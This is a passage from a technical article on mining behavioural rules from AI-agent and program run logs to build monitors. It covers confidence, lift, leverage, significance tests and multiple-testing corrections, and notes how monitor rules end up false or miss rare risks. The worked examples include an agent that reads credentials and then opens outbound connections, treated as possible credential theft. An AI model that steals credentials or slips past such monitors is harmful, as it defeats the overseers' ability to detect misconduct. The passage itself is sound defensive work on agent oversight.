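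Le Goues and Weimer improved on this by giving less weight to untrustworthy code, such as code that was recently changed, rarely run or copied from elsewhere. They argue that if a pair of calls appears in ten copies of the same passage, the evidence for a rule is not ten times as strong. Their program learned the weights from rules that people had already labelled valid or invalid. The precise version is designed only to avoid false rules, and it found 20 valid rules where WN had found 68. One of its 21 rules was false, a rate of 5%, which is compatible with a long-run rate from about 1% to 23%. In a later paper covering 1.5 million lines of code, Le Goues and Weimer report that 63% of the balanced version's rules were false, compared with 3% of the precise version's.

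Rules that describe genuine programmer habits count as false in all these figures, and Gabel and Su's experiments suggest that such habits are very common. Gabel and Su switched off their miner's filters and collected 7,848 ordering rules from ten Java programs. For each rule, their tool delayed the first call until after the second and ran the program's tests.

In 4,303 cases (55%), the rearranged program still passed, so the order was unnecessary. In another 963 cases, the tool could not break the rule, often because one function calls the other. In 1,845 more, the program crashed before it reached the second call. Gabel and Su class all 7,111 of these (91%) as likely non-rules and the other 737 as likely true. They acknowledge that the crashes are the weakest part of the 7,111, since a program may crash precisely because the order matters. To check the 55%, they read the code behind 25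 of the 4,303 rules and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as 11%.

One of Gabel and Su's examples is a program that sets a file's "archive" attribute and then its "symbolic link" attribute. The order doesn't matter, but held-out runs would probably confirm the rule. They found many unnecessary rules among both the rarely and the frequently executed ones, so requiring a high count would not filter out such rules either. The same experiment would be harder on agents because an agent can behave differently each time, so every altered task would need many repetitions.

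### The contrary finding from shopping data

Rules mined from market-basket data appear to be false far less often. For *Discovering Predictive Association Rules* (1998), Megiddo and Srikant mined three retail datasets using ordinary support and confidence thresholds, with a minimum confidence of 25% for all three. They then calculated a p-value for each accepted rule under the null hypothesis that its two sides were independent.

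| | Supermarket | Department store | Mail order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1.5 million | 570,000 | 3 million |
| Minimum support | 2% (30,000 transactions) | 1% (5,700) | 0.02% (600) |
| Accepted rules | 4,828 | 1,020 | 2,479 |
| Rules that chance could explain | 2 | 9 | 0 |

The two doubtful supermarket rules had p-values of 0.0037 and 0.0051, in the same range as those of the best rules in the randomized data. The other 4,826 supermarket rules all had p-values of 10⁻⁹ or less. Megiddo and Srikant conclude that the thresholds do an excellent job of removing statistically insignificant rules.

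Their explanation holds up for data of this size. If a product appears in 5% of baskets, a rule predicting that product must have a confidence of at least 25%, five times what independence would give. In the supermarket data, a rule that just meets both thresholds has a condition that appears in 120,000 baskets, 30,000 of which also contain the product. If the condition and the product were independent, the expected number would be 6,000, with a standard deviation of about 75, so chance could not realistically produce 30,000.

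The same percentages protect much less against chance in a small collection of agent runs, because they correspond to fewer runs. With 100 runs, a rule that just meets the thresholds has its condition in 8 runs and both its condition and its consequence in 2, which is 2% support. An unrelated event that occurs in 5% of runs would appear in at least 2 of those 8 runs about 6% of the time.

The consequence must also be fairly rare for high confidence to indicate a real association. Most products appear in few shopping baskets, but an agent may run the tests in 90% of its runs, and almost any condition then predicts "runs the tests" with high confidence. Hämäläinen and Webb give an extreme case from Covtype, a standard benchmark dataset, where the top 197,183,686 rules selected by support and confidence thresholds are all negative dependencies, meaning the condition makes the consequence less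 likely.

Even for the supermarket, the p-values are probably too small. The 1.5 million transactions came from only 6,200 customers, about 240 each, and a customer who buys the same two products every week is counted as a new independent basket each time. Correcting for this might change few results, because the margins are so wide. The null model also tests only whether the two sides of a rule are related at all, so a real rule with a useless extra condition passes easily.

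### What nobody has measured

As of December 2026, no published study appears to report what share of the rules mined from language-model agents' runs is false. The software figures are not a sound basis for estimating it, because they vary so much with the miner and the definition of "false".

The closest study in form is *AgenTest* (2026), which extracts business rules to test agents against them. Two of its authors judged 551 extracted rules, with a third person settling disagreements, and found 88.0% correct. Of the 66 wrong ones, 30 had no support in their source (one prohibited post-office-box addresses), 19 contradicted the agent's instructions or tool documentation, and 17 left out a condition. But the rules came from instructions, tool definitions and general knowledge of the field, so the errors are a language model's misreadings and inventions. A search through agent runs would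 also produce false rules based on coincidences.

*TraceCompiler* (2026) does start from runs, and turns recurring behavior into fixed workflows. It works on the principle that the order of two steps should become part of a workflow only if the flow of data supports it, which should exclude many accidental orderings. The paper reports a precision of 0.993 on AppWorld, but the reference answers came from replaying runs, and the paper describes the figure as a self-consistency check. Executing one compiled workflow also disproved the researchers' claim that a particular branch was necessary.

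Some systems use statistics to check claims about runs. In *Insights Generator* (2026), a language-model agent receives a hypothesis and must confirm or refute it across the collected runs. Its instructions forbid generalizing from fewer than 20 runs in a comparison and reserve the label "high confidence" for more than 100. These minimums are sensible, but the label doesn't account for how many hypotheses other agents have tried.

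Other studies score a whole monitor. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in detecting product bugs with a model built from three passing runs, and Ma and colleagues report the precision of their monitor's alerts. The unsafe code runs in Ma and colleagues' study cover 25 risk categories with at most four runs each, so a rule specific to one category rests on very little evidence. Alert precision may not reveal that rules are false. If two sound rules raise 95 correct alerts and 18 false rules together raise 5 wrong ones, the monitor has a precision of 95% although 90% of its rules are false.

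## What do confidence, lift and leverage show about a rule?

Without direct measurements, developers usually judge a mined rule by its support and confidence, which are computed from the runs themselves. *Beyond Support and Confidence* (Le and Lo, 2015), a study of rules mined from software, points out that false rules often have the same support and confidence as correct ones. Lift and leverage fix one weakness of confidence but have their own problems, which are worst for the rare events that security teams care about.

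### Objections to confidence

*Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) makes the best-known objection to judging a rule by its confidence. In its invented grocery store, 25% of customers buy tea, 90% buy coffee and 20% buy both. The rule "if a customer buys tea, the customer buys coffee" has a high confidence, 80%, even though tea buyers are less likely than the average customer to buy coffee.

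Rule 1 from the invented coding-agent data has the same flaw. The agent runs the tests in 85% of runs where it edits a configuration file, 91% of runs where it doesn't, and 90% of all runs. A reader would probably assume that the edit prompts the agent to test, but the agent tests slightly less often in runs with an edit. A search with a confidence threshold of 80% would also accept the opposite rule, "if the agent does not edit a configuration file, it runs the tests".

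Brin and colleagues show the same thing with census data on 30,370 people. Thresholds of 1% for support and 50% for confidence let through both "Many people over 40 have never served in the military" and the same claim about people 40 or younger. The strongest link in the data was between having served and being over 40. That rule also passed, but with the lowest support of the four accepted rules, so a list sorted by support would put it last.

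A confidence threshold can also exclude a good rule. In an example with invented figures from the textbook chapter *Association Analysis*, half of tea drinkers use honey, so a threshold of 70% would exclude the rule "if tea, then honey", even though only 2.5% of people who don't drink tea use honey. The figures for Rule 2 are very similar. The agent opens an outbound connection in 50% of the runs in which it reads credentials and in 4.5% of the others.

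Misleadingly high confidence is most common when some events occur in almost every record. The same chapter describes census data with 2,113 yes/no items, of which 1,735 occur in under 1% of records and 20 in over 90%. At a support threshold of 0.05%, a search found 18,847 frequent pairs among these rare and near-universal items, and 93% of them joined a rare item to a near-universal one. Agent logs are probably skewed in the same way, since almost every coding run includes a file read.

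Defenders of confidence can reply that a monitor needs it because it gives the alert rate of an enforced rule, which for Rule 1 is 15% of the runs with a configuration edit. Lift can't supply this rate, since a lift of 0.94 means an alert rate of 15% if the consequence occurs in 90% of all runs, but 91% if it occurs in 10%. Brin and colleagues themselves accept confidence for a similar purpose, judging whether a statement is true often enough to make a marketing campaign effective.

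The alert rate equals the false-alarm rate only if all the runs used to estimate it were compliant. Despite the reply, the original objection still holds as advice on how to word the rule, because the agent skipped the tests in 100 runs and Rule 1 covers only 30 of them. An overseer who wants the agent to test its work should probably drop the condition and enforce "the agent always runs the tests".

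### Confidence and sample size

A confidence of 100% can come from one run or ten thousand. Exact 95% intervals for a proportion show that the uncertainty around the three invented rules differs greatly.

| | Runs with the condition | Confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 200 | 85% | 79–90% |
| Rule 2 | 10 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Rule 3 | 1 | 100% | 2.5–100% |

*Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (Liu, Zhang and Wong, 2011) gives an example with 1,000 records, half of which belong to one class. If a condition occurs in five records and all five belong to the class, the confidence is 100%, but the p-value is 0.062, above the customary limit of 0.05. A weaker rule can miss that limit even when it covers more records. If a condition occurs in 200 records and the confidence is 55%, the p-value is 0.133.

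The traditional safeguard against flukes is a minimum support, and Brin and colleagues mention this as one of its purposes. But it treats all rare events alike. In the invented data, only a threshold between two and five runs would remove Rule 3 and keep Rule 2. Liu, Zhang and Wong add that rules differ in both coverage and confidence, so thresholds on both that are strict enough to remove every fluke may also remove many real rules.

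They nevertheless recommend keeping a minimum confidence alongside p-values. In their view, the minimum expresses how strong a rule must be to matter in a given field, which only an expert in that field can decide and which does not depend on sample size. This seems right for monitors, since a real regularity can still have too many exceptions to be worth enforcing.

### Which condition matters?

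A rule can have several conditions, and its confidence does not show which of them contribute. In an imaginary database of 1,000 patients that Hämäläinen and Webb use as an example, 40% of smokers have heart disease. The figure is also 40% among smokers who drink coffee, so "if smoking and coffee, then heart disease" has the same confidence as the rule without coffee. In the same database, 80.0% of people who do sports are free of heart disease, compared with 80.8% of women who do sports. The rule for women has slightly higher confidence, but Hämäläinen and Webb attribute the difference to chance.

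The obvious remedy is to compare each rule with its simpler versions. Smoking alone gives a confidence of 40%, and adding coffee leaves it at 40%, so coffee contributes nothing. Adding stress to smoking raises confidence to 50%, while stress alone gives 30%, so both conditions seem to matter in that rule. Confidence works well enough for these comparisons if the groups are large, but a search that reports each rule separately won't make them.

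These comparisons don't help if the table omits the condition that matters. *Association Analysis* gives an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when the data are divided into groups. Of the customers who bought a high-definition television, 55% also bought an exercise machine, compared with 45% of the other customers. But the television buyers were slightly less likely to buy the machine among both students (10% against 11.8%) and working adults (57.7% against 58.1%). The combined figures show the opposite because working adults bought more of both products.

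The type of task could have the same effect on agent runs. Deployment tasks may require both credentials and outbound connections, while documentation tasks require neither. A search over both types of task together would then link the two events even if they were unrelated within each type. Switching to lift or leverage would not help, because both also indicate a positive association in the combined data of the television example.

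### How lift and leverage work

Lift and leverage both compare how often two events occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. Let P(A) be the share of runs in which A occurs, P(B) the share in which B occurs, and P(A and B) the share in which both occur. If A and B were independent, the last figure would equal P(A) × P(B). Lift takes the ratio of the observed share to this expected share, and leverage takes the difference:

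lift = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B)) = confidence ÷ P(B)

leverage = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(A) × (confidence − P(B))

A lift above 1 or a leverage above 0 means the events occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Hämäläinen and Webb trace leverage to Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, who proposed it in 1991 without naming it, and note that the statistician Udny Yule had used the same quantity in 1912. Brin and colleagues called lift "interest" and used it alongside a chi-squared test of whether the association was statistically significant.

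Rule 1 has a confidence of 0.85, and the agent runs the tests in 90% of all runs, so the lift is 0.85 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.94. The leverage is 0.17 − 0.20 × 0.90 = −0.01. The same steps give the values in the other rows.

| | Runs with both events | Expected if independent | Confidence | Lift | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 (edit, tests) | 170 | 180 | 85% | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Rule 2 (credentials, connection) | 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 10 | 0.0045 |
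| Rule 3 (rare command, connection) | 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 20 | 0.00095 |

Lift and leverage both show that Rule 1 is a negative association, which answers the objection raised by the tea and coffee example. Lift ranks Rule 3 highest, while leverage ranks Rule 2 highest.

Rule 3's lift is about as high as it can be. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a rule's lift cannot exceed 1 ÷ P(B), which is 20 when the consequence occurs in 5% of runs. A rule based on a single run reaches this maximum whenever that run contains the consequence. If the rare command is unrelated to the network, the chance of this is 5%. A log with 100 such commands that each occurred once would therefore yield five such rules on average, all with a lift of 20 and a confidence of 100%. Hämäläinen and Webb describe a similar case in their patient database, where the only user of pine bark extract has no heart disease. They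 warn that lift ranks coincidental "noise rules" highly and recommend using it only with a significance test.

Leverage is less vulnerable to single coincidences because it depends on the number of runs involved. Multiplying it by the 1,000 runs in the data gives the excess over what independence predicts: 4.5 runs for Rule 2 and 0.95 runs for Rule 3. Because it depends on the number of runs, leverage is also small for every rare event. Even if the agent had opened an outbound connection in all ten runs in which it read credentials, the leverage of Rule 2 would have been only 0.0095.

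Two routine events can easily have higher leverage than Rule 2. If each occurs in 500 of the 1,000 runs, independence predicts that they coincide in 250. If they coincide in 260, the leverage is 0.01, more than twice that of Rule 2, although chance alone would produce an excess of at least ten runs about one time in nine. A search that kept the 100 rules with the highest leverage could return only such pairs and miss the possible credential theft.

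Lift and leverage can rank the same table at opposite extremes. *Association Analysis* uses nine measures to rank ten two-by-two tables chosen to show how the measures differ. One table ranks first by lift and last by leverage. In it, one event occurs in 2,544 of 10,000 records and the other in 65, of which 61 also contain the first. Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004), in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, warn that such measures can give conflicting information about the same pattern and that practitioners often apply one without considering better alternatives.

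Whether leverage or lift is the better measure depends on the purpose, as Hämäläinen and Webb show with an example of 100 apples. Of 60 red apples, 55 are sweet, and all 40 green ones are bitter. The rule "if red, then sweet" has a leverage of 0.22 and a lift of 1.67. The narrower rule "if red and big, then sweet" covers 40 apples, all of them sweet, and has a lower leverage (0.18) but a higher lift (1.82). The first rule is better for sorting the whole crop into sweet and bitter, while the second is better for picking apples for guests.

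A monitor is usually in the host's position. It needs a rule with few exceptions among the runs where the condition holds, and how well the rule sorts the other runs matters less, so lift or confidence is more suitable than leverage. But Hämäläinen and Webb add that rules chosen for how well they sort all cases tend to hold up better on new data. They make an exception for rare but serious cases, where a search guided by overall association may miss the rule. They give the example of a gene variant that strongly predicts a disease, and an agent reading credentials before contacting an outside computer is a similar case.

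### Direction

Swapping A and B changes neither lift nor leverage, so these measures cannot distinguish a rule from its reverse. The reverse of Rule 2, "If the agent opens an outbound connection, it reads a credentials file", has the same lift of 10 and the same leverage. But its confidence is 10%, compared with 50% for Rule 2, because the agent read credentials in only 5 of the 50 runs with an outbound connection. A monitor that enforced the reversed rule would raise an alert in nine out of ten runs with a connection.

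Hämäläinen and Webb regard the arrow in such a rule as largely a convention, because statistical dependence is symmetric and people often choose the direction with the higher confidence. The arrow also doesn't indicate order in time. In the table behind Rule 2, a run in which the agent reads a password and then contacts an outside computer looks the same as one in which it makes the contact first, even though only the first run could be theft of that password.

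Conviction is a less common measure that does have a direction. Le and Lo include it among the 38 measures they compare, with the formula

conviction = P(A) × P(not B) ÷ P(A and not B)

Conviction is the number of breaches expected under independence divided by the number observed, so values above 1 mean that the agent breaks the rule less often than independence predicts. For Rule 1, independence predicts 20 breaches and the data contain 30, which gives 0.67. Rule 2 has a conviction of 1.9, and its reverse has 1.1. Conviction suits a monitor because it focuses on breaches, but like lift, it can be high for a coincidental rule. Rule 3 has no breaches, so the formula divides by zero, and programs that treat the result as infinite will rank Rule 3 first.

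### Adding runs that contain neither event

Lift and leverage also depend on runs that have nothing to do with the rule. Suppose the company adds to its collection 1,000 question-and-answer sessions in which the agent neither edits a configuration file nor runs any tests. Rule 1's lift and leverage change, even though the agent's behavior in coding tasks stays the same.

| Runs in the collection | Confidence | Lift | Leverage |
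|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85% | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| 1,059 | 85% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 85% | 1.89 | 0.04 |

Adding only 59 sessions removes the negative association, and adding 1,000 creates a fairly strong positive one. If everything else stays the same, lift grows in proportion to the total number of sessions, so adding 1,000 would raise the lift of Rule 2 from 10 to 20. Its leverage would fall from 0.0045 to about 0.0024.

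A measure is null-invariant if adding cases with neither event leaves its value unchanged. Tan, Kumar and Srivastava list this among the properties to check before choosing a measure, and *Re-examination of interestingness measures in pattern mining* calls it critical for large data sets. *Association Analysis* gives the example of a search for related words, where adding articles about ice fishing to a collection of documents should not change how closely "data" and "mining" appear to be linked. Only three of the ten symmetric measures that the chapter compares on this point are null-invariant. One is the cosine, P(A and B) ÷ √(P(A) × P(B)), which stays at 0.40 for Rule 1 however many sessions with neither event the company adds.

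A null-invariant measure ignores the number of runs that contain neither event, so it can't show whether the association is positive or negative. When 170 runs contain both events, 30 contain only the edit and 730 contain only the tests, whether the two events are independent depends on how many runs contain neither. Confidence ignores that number, which makes it null-invariant and is also why it doesn't reveal the problem with Rule 1.

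The sensitivity of lift can be useful. Cellier, Ducasse and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mining-based Techniques*, search the execution records of software tests for rules of the form "if a test executes this line, it fails". Adding a passing test that does not execute the line leaves the confidence unchanged but reasonably raises the lift, because the test is further evidence that tests rarely fail when they don't execute the line. Cellier and colleagues therefore use lift to indicate whether a rule is true. But the meaning of the lift depends on the choice of tests, and a developer could raise it by adding many trivial tests of this kind.

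Before computing either measure for agent runs, someone has to decide which runs belong to the population. The question-and-answer sessions belong in the table if the monitor will also watch such sessions. If it will only watch coding tasks, including them makes Rule 1 look like a discovery. Readers can't properly interpret a lift reported by a company unless the company also describes the collection of runs.

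### Measures for events in order

Extending leverage to ordered events requires an estimate of how often a sequence would occur if the order did not matter. Multiplying the frequencies of the single events does not work, because almost any sequence will turn up somewhere in a long enough run.

Petitjean, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mining top-k sequential patterns under leverage*, use the sentences of *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* to demonstrate the problem. The most frequent two-word sequence, allowing other words in between, is "and … and", which occurs in 13% of sentences. The next two are "and … to" (9.8%) and "to … and" (9.1%). These sequences are frequent because the words themselves are common, and the order of the words hardly matters.

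The program Skopus estimates the expected support of a sequence from its rearrangements. It splits the sequence into two parts in every possible way. For each split, it lists all the ways to interleave the parts without changing the order inside either part, and averages the support of the resulting sequences. The expected support is the highest of these averages, and the leverage is the observed support minus the expected support. The sequence "and … to" has only one split and two possible orders, with supports of 9.8% and 9.1%. Its expected support is their average, 9.45%, so its leverage is only 0.35 percentage points.

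A sequence of three events has three splits. Suppose that "edit, test, commit" occurs in 50% of a coding agent's runs. "Test, edit, commit" and "edit, commit, test" each occur in 20%, and "commit, edit, test" and "test, commit, edit" each occur in 5%. (These figures are invented, and they need not add up to 100% because a run can contain several of the sequences.)

| Split | Possible interleavings and their support | Average |
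|---|---|---|
| "edit, test" and "commit" | edit, test, commit (50%); edit, commit, test (20%); commit, edit, test (5%) | 25% |
| "edit, commit" and "test" | edit, test, commit (50%); edit, commit, test (20%); test, edit, commit (20%) | 30% |
| "test, commit" and "edit" | edit, test, commit (50%); test, edit, commit (20%); test, commit, edit (5%) | 25% |

The expected support is 30%, so the leverage is 20 percentage points. Skopus uses the highest average because one adequate explanation of a pattern is enough. If the agent usually edits before it commits and may test at any point, "edit, test, commit" is not a separate regularity.

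Petitjean and colleagues compared ways of ranking patterns on 10,000 artificial sequences, which had ten event types and initially averaged about ten events in length. They then planted between one and ten patterns, each in 5% to 20% of the sequences, and counted how many appeared in the top 20 results. Ranking by leverage recovered every pattern when there were five or fewer, while ranking by support recovered at most one. With ten patterns, leverage recovered 40%, the best competing method recovered 20%, and support recovered none.

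However, Skopus fills a list of 20 even when the data contain fewer real patterns. When the researchers planted a single pattern, at least 19 of the entries were fragments of it or accidental sequences. Skopus ranks patterns but gives no cut-off below which they are probably false. Petitjean and colleagues explain that a significance test would require further assumptions about how the sequences arise, which they chose to avoid.

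The method also works poorly on repetitive behavior. An agent that edits, tests, edits again and tests again produces both "edit, test" and "test, edit" in the same run. If every run looks like this, both sequences have a support of 100% and a leverage of zero, even though the response rule "whenever the agent edits, a test follows" has a confidence of 100%. Coding agents work in such loops much of the time, so a search based on Skopus could miss some of their most consistent habits.

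### Which measure finds correct rules?

Le and Lo compared 38 measures on execution records from 14 Java programs, searching for rules such as "after opening a file, the program eventually closes it". To apply the measures to ordered events, they slid a window along each record and counted the windows in which one call followed another. This method works with any of the measures, but it inflates the counts. With a window of ten calls, two neighboring calls that the program made only once can be counted in nine windows.

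Le and Lo ranked the rules by each measure and counted how many of the top entries were among 683 rules already known to be correct for 31 Java classes and interfaces. Seven measures did better than confidence and eleven did better than support. The best improved on support by up to 23% and on confidence by up to 19%.

The odds ratio was significantly better than both. It divides the odds of the consequence when the condition holds by the odds when it does not. For Rule 2, the odds are 5 to 5 with the condition and 45 to 945 without it, so the odds ratio is 21. Rule 1 has an odds ratio of 0.54. Rule 3 has no exceptions, so calculating its odds ratio again means dividing by zero. This may be partly why the odds ratio worked best when combined with support, which would push a rule based on one run far down the list. This combination significantly outperformed support plus confidence in several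 settings.

These results give a modest reason to look beyond confidence when mining rules. They come from comparing 38 measures on one set of rules, so the best measure may owe part of its lead to luck. As in other studies of software rules, a genuine habit that nothing requires would also count as an error. An agent has no comparable list of correct rules. Le and Lo report that "leverage" combined with support also beat support plus confidence, but they define leverage as confidence minus P(A) × P(B). They call the leverage described here "Piatetsky-Shapiro".

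### Estimates from a single search

A rule can score high on any of these measures because of chance variation in the sample. All of them are calculated from the shares of runs in which events occur, and *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules* warns that such estimates are very poor for combinations with low counts. Rule 2 has a lift of 10, but its true confidence could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so its true lift could be anywhere from about 4 to 16, even if the 5% frequency of outbound connections is exactly right.

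None of the formulas includes the number of rules that the search tried, either, so Rule 2 has the same confidence, lift and leverage whether it was the only rule tested or one of 12,480 candidates. If the agent read credentials and opened outbound connections independently, the chance that at least five of the ten credential reads would coincide with a connection is about 1 in 19,000. That would be strong evidence for Rule 2 if a security team had thought of it in advance and tested nothing else. But a search through 12,480 candidates, none of them real, could produce an average of up to 0.7 rules with evidence at least that strong.

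## How can a search limit the chance of accepting any false rule?

The standard remedy is to require a p-value much smaller than 0.05 for each rule, so that even a search through 12,480 unrelated candidates would probably accept none of them. The aim is to keep the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of accepting any false rule, below a limit α, usually 5%. Several methods do this, and they differ mainly in how many real rules they miss.

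### Fisher's exact test

Every rule first needs a p-value, and Fisher's exact test calculates one from the rule's two-by-two table. For Rule 2, imagine the 1,000 runs as a deck of cards, with a mark on the 50 cards for runs in which the agent opened an outbound connection. If reading credentials has nothing to do with connections, the ten runs with a credentials read are like ten cards dealt at random. The p-value is the probability of dealing at least five marked cards. (Agent runs may not behave like a well-shuffled deck, since runs on the same task tend to be alike.)

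In general, suppose that N runs include n with the consequence and x with the condition. Under the null model, the probability that exactly k runs contain both is

P(k) = C(n, k) × C(N − n, x − k) ÷ C(N, x)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If a runs actually contain both, the one-sided p-value is the sum of these probabilities from a up to the largest possible count:

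p = P(a) + P(a + 1) + … + P(the smaller of n and x)

For Rule 2, N = 1,000, n = 50, x = 10 and a = 5.

| Credentials reads with a connection | Probability under the null model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0000513 |
| 6 | 0.0000020 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.0000001 |
| Total (the p-value) | 0.0000534 |

Rule 3 has only one run with the condition, so its p-value is the chance that a single card is marked, 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05. Rule 1 has a p-value above 0.99 because the statistical test detects only positive associations, and the agent ran the tests less often than expected after an edit.

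Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, prefers this test to the more familiar chi-squared test, which is unreliable for small counts. If the two events in Rule 2 were independent, the expected number of runs with both would be only one half, so the standard chi-squared formula gives a p-value of about 0.00000000005, which is roughly a million times too small.

Webb also uses Fisher's test to check that each part of a longer condition contributes. For a rule "if A and B occur, C occurs", the test compares how often C occurs in runs that contain both A and B with how often it occurs in runs that contain only A, and then in runs that contain only B. The rule has to pass every comparison, which makes a false rule harder to accept, so the extra tests on a single rule need no correction of their own.

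### The Bonferroni correction

A search needs to correct for the number of rules it tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of candidates m and accepts a rule only if its p-value is at most α ÷ m. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of 12,480 false candidates has at most a 0.05 ÷ 12,480 chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%, however closely the candidates are related.

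For 12,480 candidates, the threshold is about 0.000004. Rule 3's p-value is more than 12,000 times the threshold and Rule 2's is 13 times the threshold, so the search accepts neither. Rule 2 would have passed, though, if the agent had opened a connection in six of the ten runs instead of five, which would have lowered its p-value to 0.000002.

The company could accept Rule 2 only by raising α to 67%, which would make the guarantee very weak. Raising α after seeing the results would also be cheating. Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues (2015), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, insist that the user must set α, which expresses how much risk they will take, before seeing the data.

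The Holm procedure is a slightly more lenient version with the same guarantee. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α ÷ m, the next with α ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The extra leniency hardly matters in a large search. After 160 acceptances, the threshold for the next rule would be 0.05 ÷ 12,320, still about 0.000004.

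Many rules can pass such thresholds, although Webb expected hardly any to do so before trying it. In a collection of 88,162 shopping baskets with 16,470 products, the threshold for rules with up to four conditions was about 10⁻²¹, and 5,088 rules still passed. In a smaller set of 3,177 gene sequences, 395 rules passed. Rules can pass the correction when enough records support each one, but collections of agent runs often have too few.

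### Which candidates count?

The number m must include every candidate that the search could have accepted, even those that a minimum support removes before testing. In *Discovering significant rules*, Webb demonstrates this with random data sets of 10,000 records and 100 yes/no variables. Each variable was true half the time and independent of all the others, so every rule was false. In one data set, 12 rules had both sides true in more than 2,600 records, the minimum support. Correcting for only those 12 tests gives a threshold of about 0.004, and two of the rules passed it with p-values of 0.001.

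Those 12 rules had high support because chance inflated it, and the number of inflated rules depends on how many candidates the search started with. Webb criticizes the program STUCCO for counting only the candidates that remain after filtering.

### Tarone's correction

However, a search can safely leave some candidates out of the count. The statistician Robert Tarone pointed out in 1990 that if an event is very rare, no possible outcome would give it a small p-value. Suppose a rule's condition occurs in 2 of the 1,000 runs and its consequence in 50. The p-value is lowest if both runs contain the consequence, which would happen by chance with probability C(50, 2) ÷ C(1,000, 2), or about 0.0025. The rule can't pass a threshold of 0.000004, so it can't become a false discovery at that threshold and adds nothing to the family-wise error rate.

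Dropping such candidates raises the threshold, though, and a higher threshold may make some of them able to pass again. Tarone's solution is to choose the largest threshold δ for which

δ × m(δ) ≤ α

where m(δ) is the number of candidates whose smallest attainable p-value is at most δ. These are the testable candidates. The table applies this to the 12,480 candidates, on the simplifying assumption that every consequence occurs in 50 runs. The counts in the third column are invented.

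| Runs with the condition | Smallest attainable p-value | Candidates with at least this many runs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 12,480 | 624 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 5,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0000056 | 3,000 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00000026 | 2,000 | 0.0005 |

The product first drops below 0.05 at four runs. The correction therefore counts only the 3,000 candidates in that row, and the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.000017. This is four times the Bonferroni threshold, but Rule 2 still fails. It would pass only if at most 936 candidates were testable.

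This differs from the filter that Webb warns against because whether a candidate is testable depends only on how many runs contain the condition and how many contain the consequence, each counted separately. It doesn't depend on how many contain both, which is the number that chance can exaggerate and that the test then evaluates. A filter can therefore safely require a minimum number of runs with the condition, but not a minimum support.

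Events that occur in nearly every run are untestable too. If the agent reads a file in 999 runs out of 1,000, no consequence can be much more common in those runs than in general. Llinares López and colleagues calculate the exact minimum p-value for such cases and leave them out of the count, while earlier programs included them.

The correction helps little in a search over single events, since most event types in a log occur in more than a handful of runs. It can help a great deal when a search allows combinations, because most combinations are rare. For a sense of scale, *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, a neuroscience methods paper, puts the number of possible subgraphs of a seven-node directed network at about 10¹⁴, far too many for a plain Bonferroni correction.

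### How LAMP finds the threshold

Tarone's method requires knowing how often every candidate's condition occurs, which seems to mean listing them all. According to Llinares López and colleagues, data miners largely ignored it for that reason until 2013, when Terada and colleagues published LAMP, the Limitless-Arity Multiple-testing Procedure. ("Arity" here is the number of events in a condition.) LAMP looks for conditions associated with one fixed outcome, such as "the agent opens an outbound connection". The original program started from a high minimum count and worked down, mining the data again at each step. Later versions work upwards in a single pass:

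1. Set the minimum count σ to 1.
2. Let the mining program go through the conditions one by one, and put each condition that occurs in at least σ runs on a list.
3. After each addition, multiply the length of the list by the smallest p-value attainable with σ runs. While the product exceeds α, raise σ by 1 and strike off every condition that occurs in fewer than σ runs.
4. When the mining program has finished, divide α by the length of the list to get the threshold.
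5. Calculate Fisher's p-value for each condition on the list and accept those at or below the threshold.

The single pass is fast because adding an event to a condition never makes the condition more common. Once "reads credentials and edits a configuration file" falls below σ, the program can skip every longer condition that contains both events. To cover 40 possible outcomes, a company could run the procedure once per outcome with α set to 0.05 ÷ 40.

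### Westfall–Young permutation

Tarone's correction and LAMP still count overlapping candidates as separate chances of accepting a false rule, and candidates from agent logs overlap heavily. For example, if an agent nearly always stages changes just before committing them, "stages changes" and "commits" occur in almost the same runs, so a rule about one will be a fluke whenever the same rule about the other is.

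A method by the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young measures the effect of overlap directly. For the outcome "opens an outbound connection", a program shuffles the column of 50 yeses and 950 noes among the runs and leaves everything else in place. Any link between the outcome and the conditions is now accidental, but the conditions overlap exactly as before. The program calculates the p-value of every candidate on the shuffled data and records only the smallest, which is the strongest result that chance produced in that shuffle. It repeats this, say, 10,000 times. The threshold is the largest value with at most 500 of the 10,000 recorded minima at or below it. With this threshold, a search on data with no real rules would accept something at most 5% of the time.

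Suppose the 12,480 candidates consisted of 624 groups of 20, and the 20 conditions in each group always occurred in the same runs. Each shuffle would then give 624 distinct chances of a small p-value instead of 12,480. The threshold would be at least about 0.00008, compared with 0.000004 under Bonferroni, and Rule 2 would pass, along with the 19 copies of it in its group. If the conditions did not overlap at all, shuffling would raise the threshold much less.

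Ignoring overlap can make the threshold much stricter than necessary. Llinares López and colleagues estimated the actual error rate under LAMP's threshold on benchmark data, including shopping and web-browsing records and the structures of chemical compounds. When the permitted rate was α, the actual rate was between α/2 and α/100, depending on the data set. For a permitted rate of 5%, that means an actual rate between 2.5% and 0.05%, and the search misses rules that a looser threshold could have found within the permitted risk.

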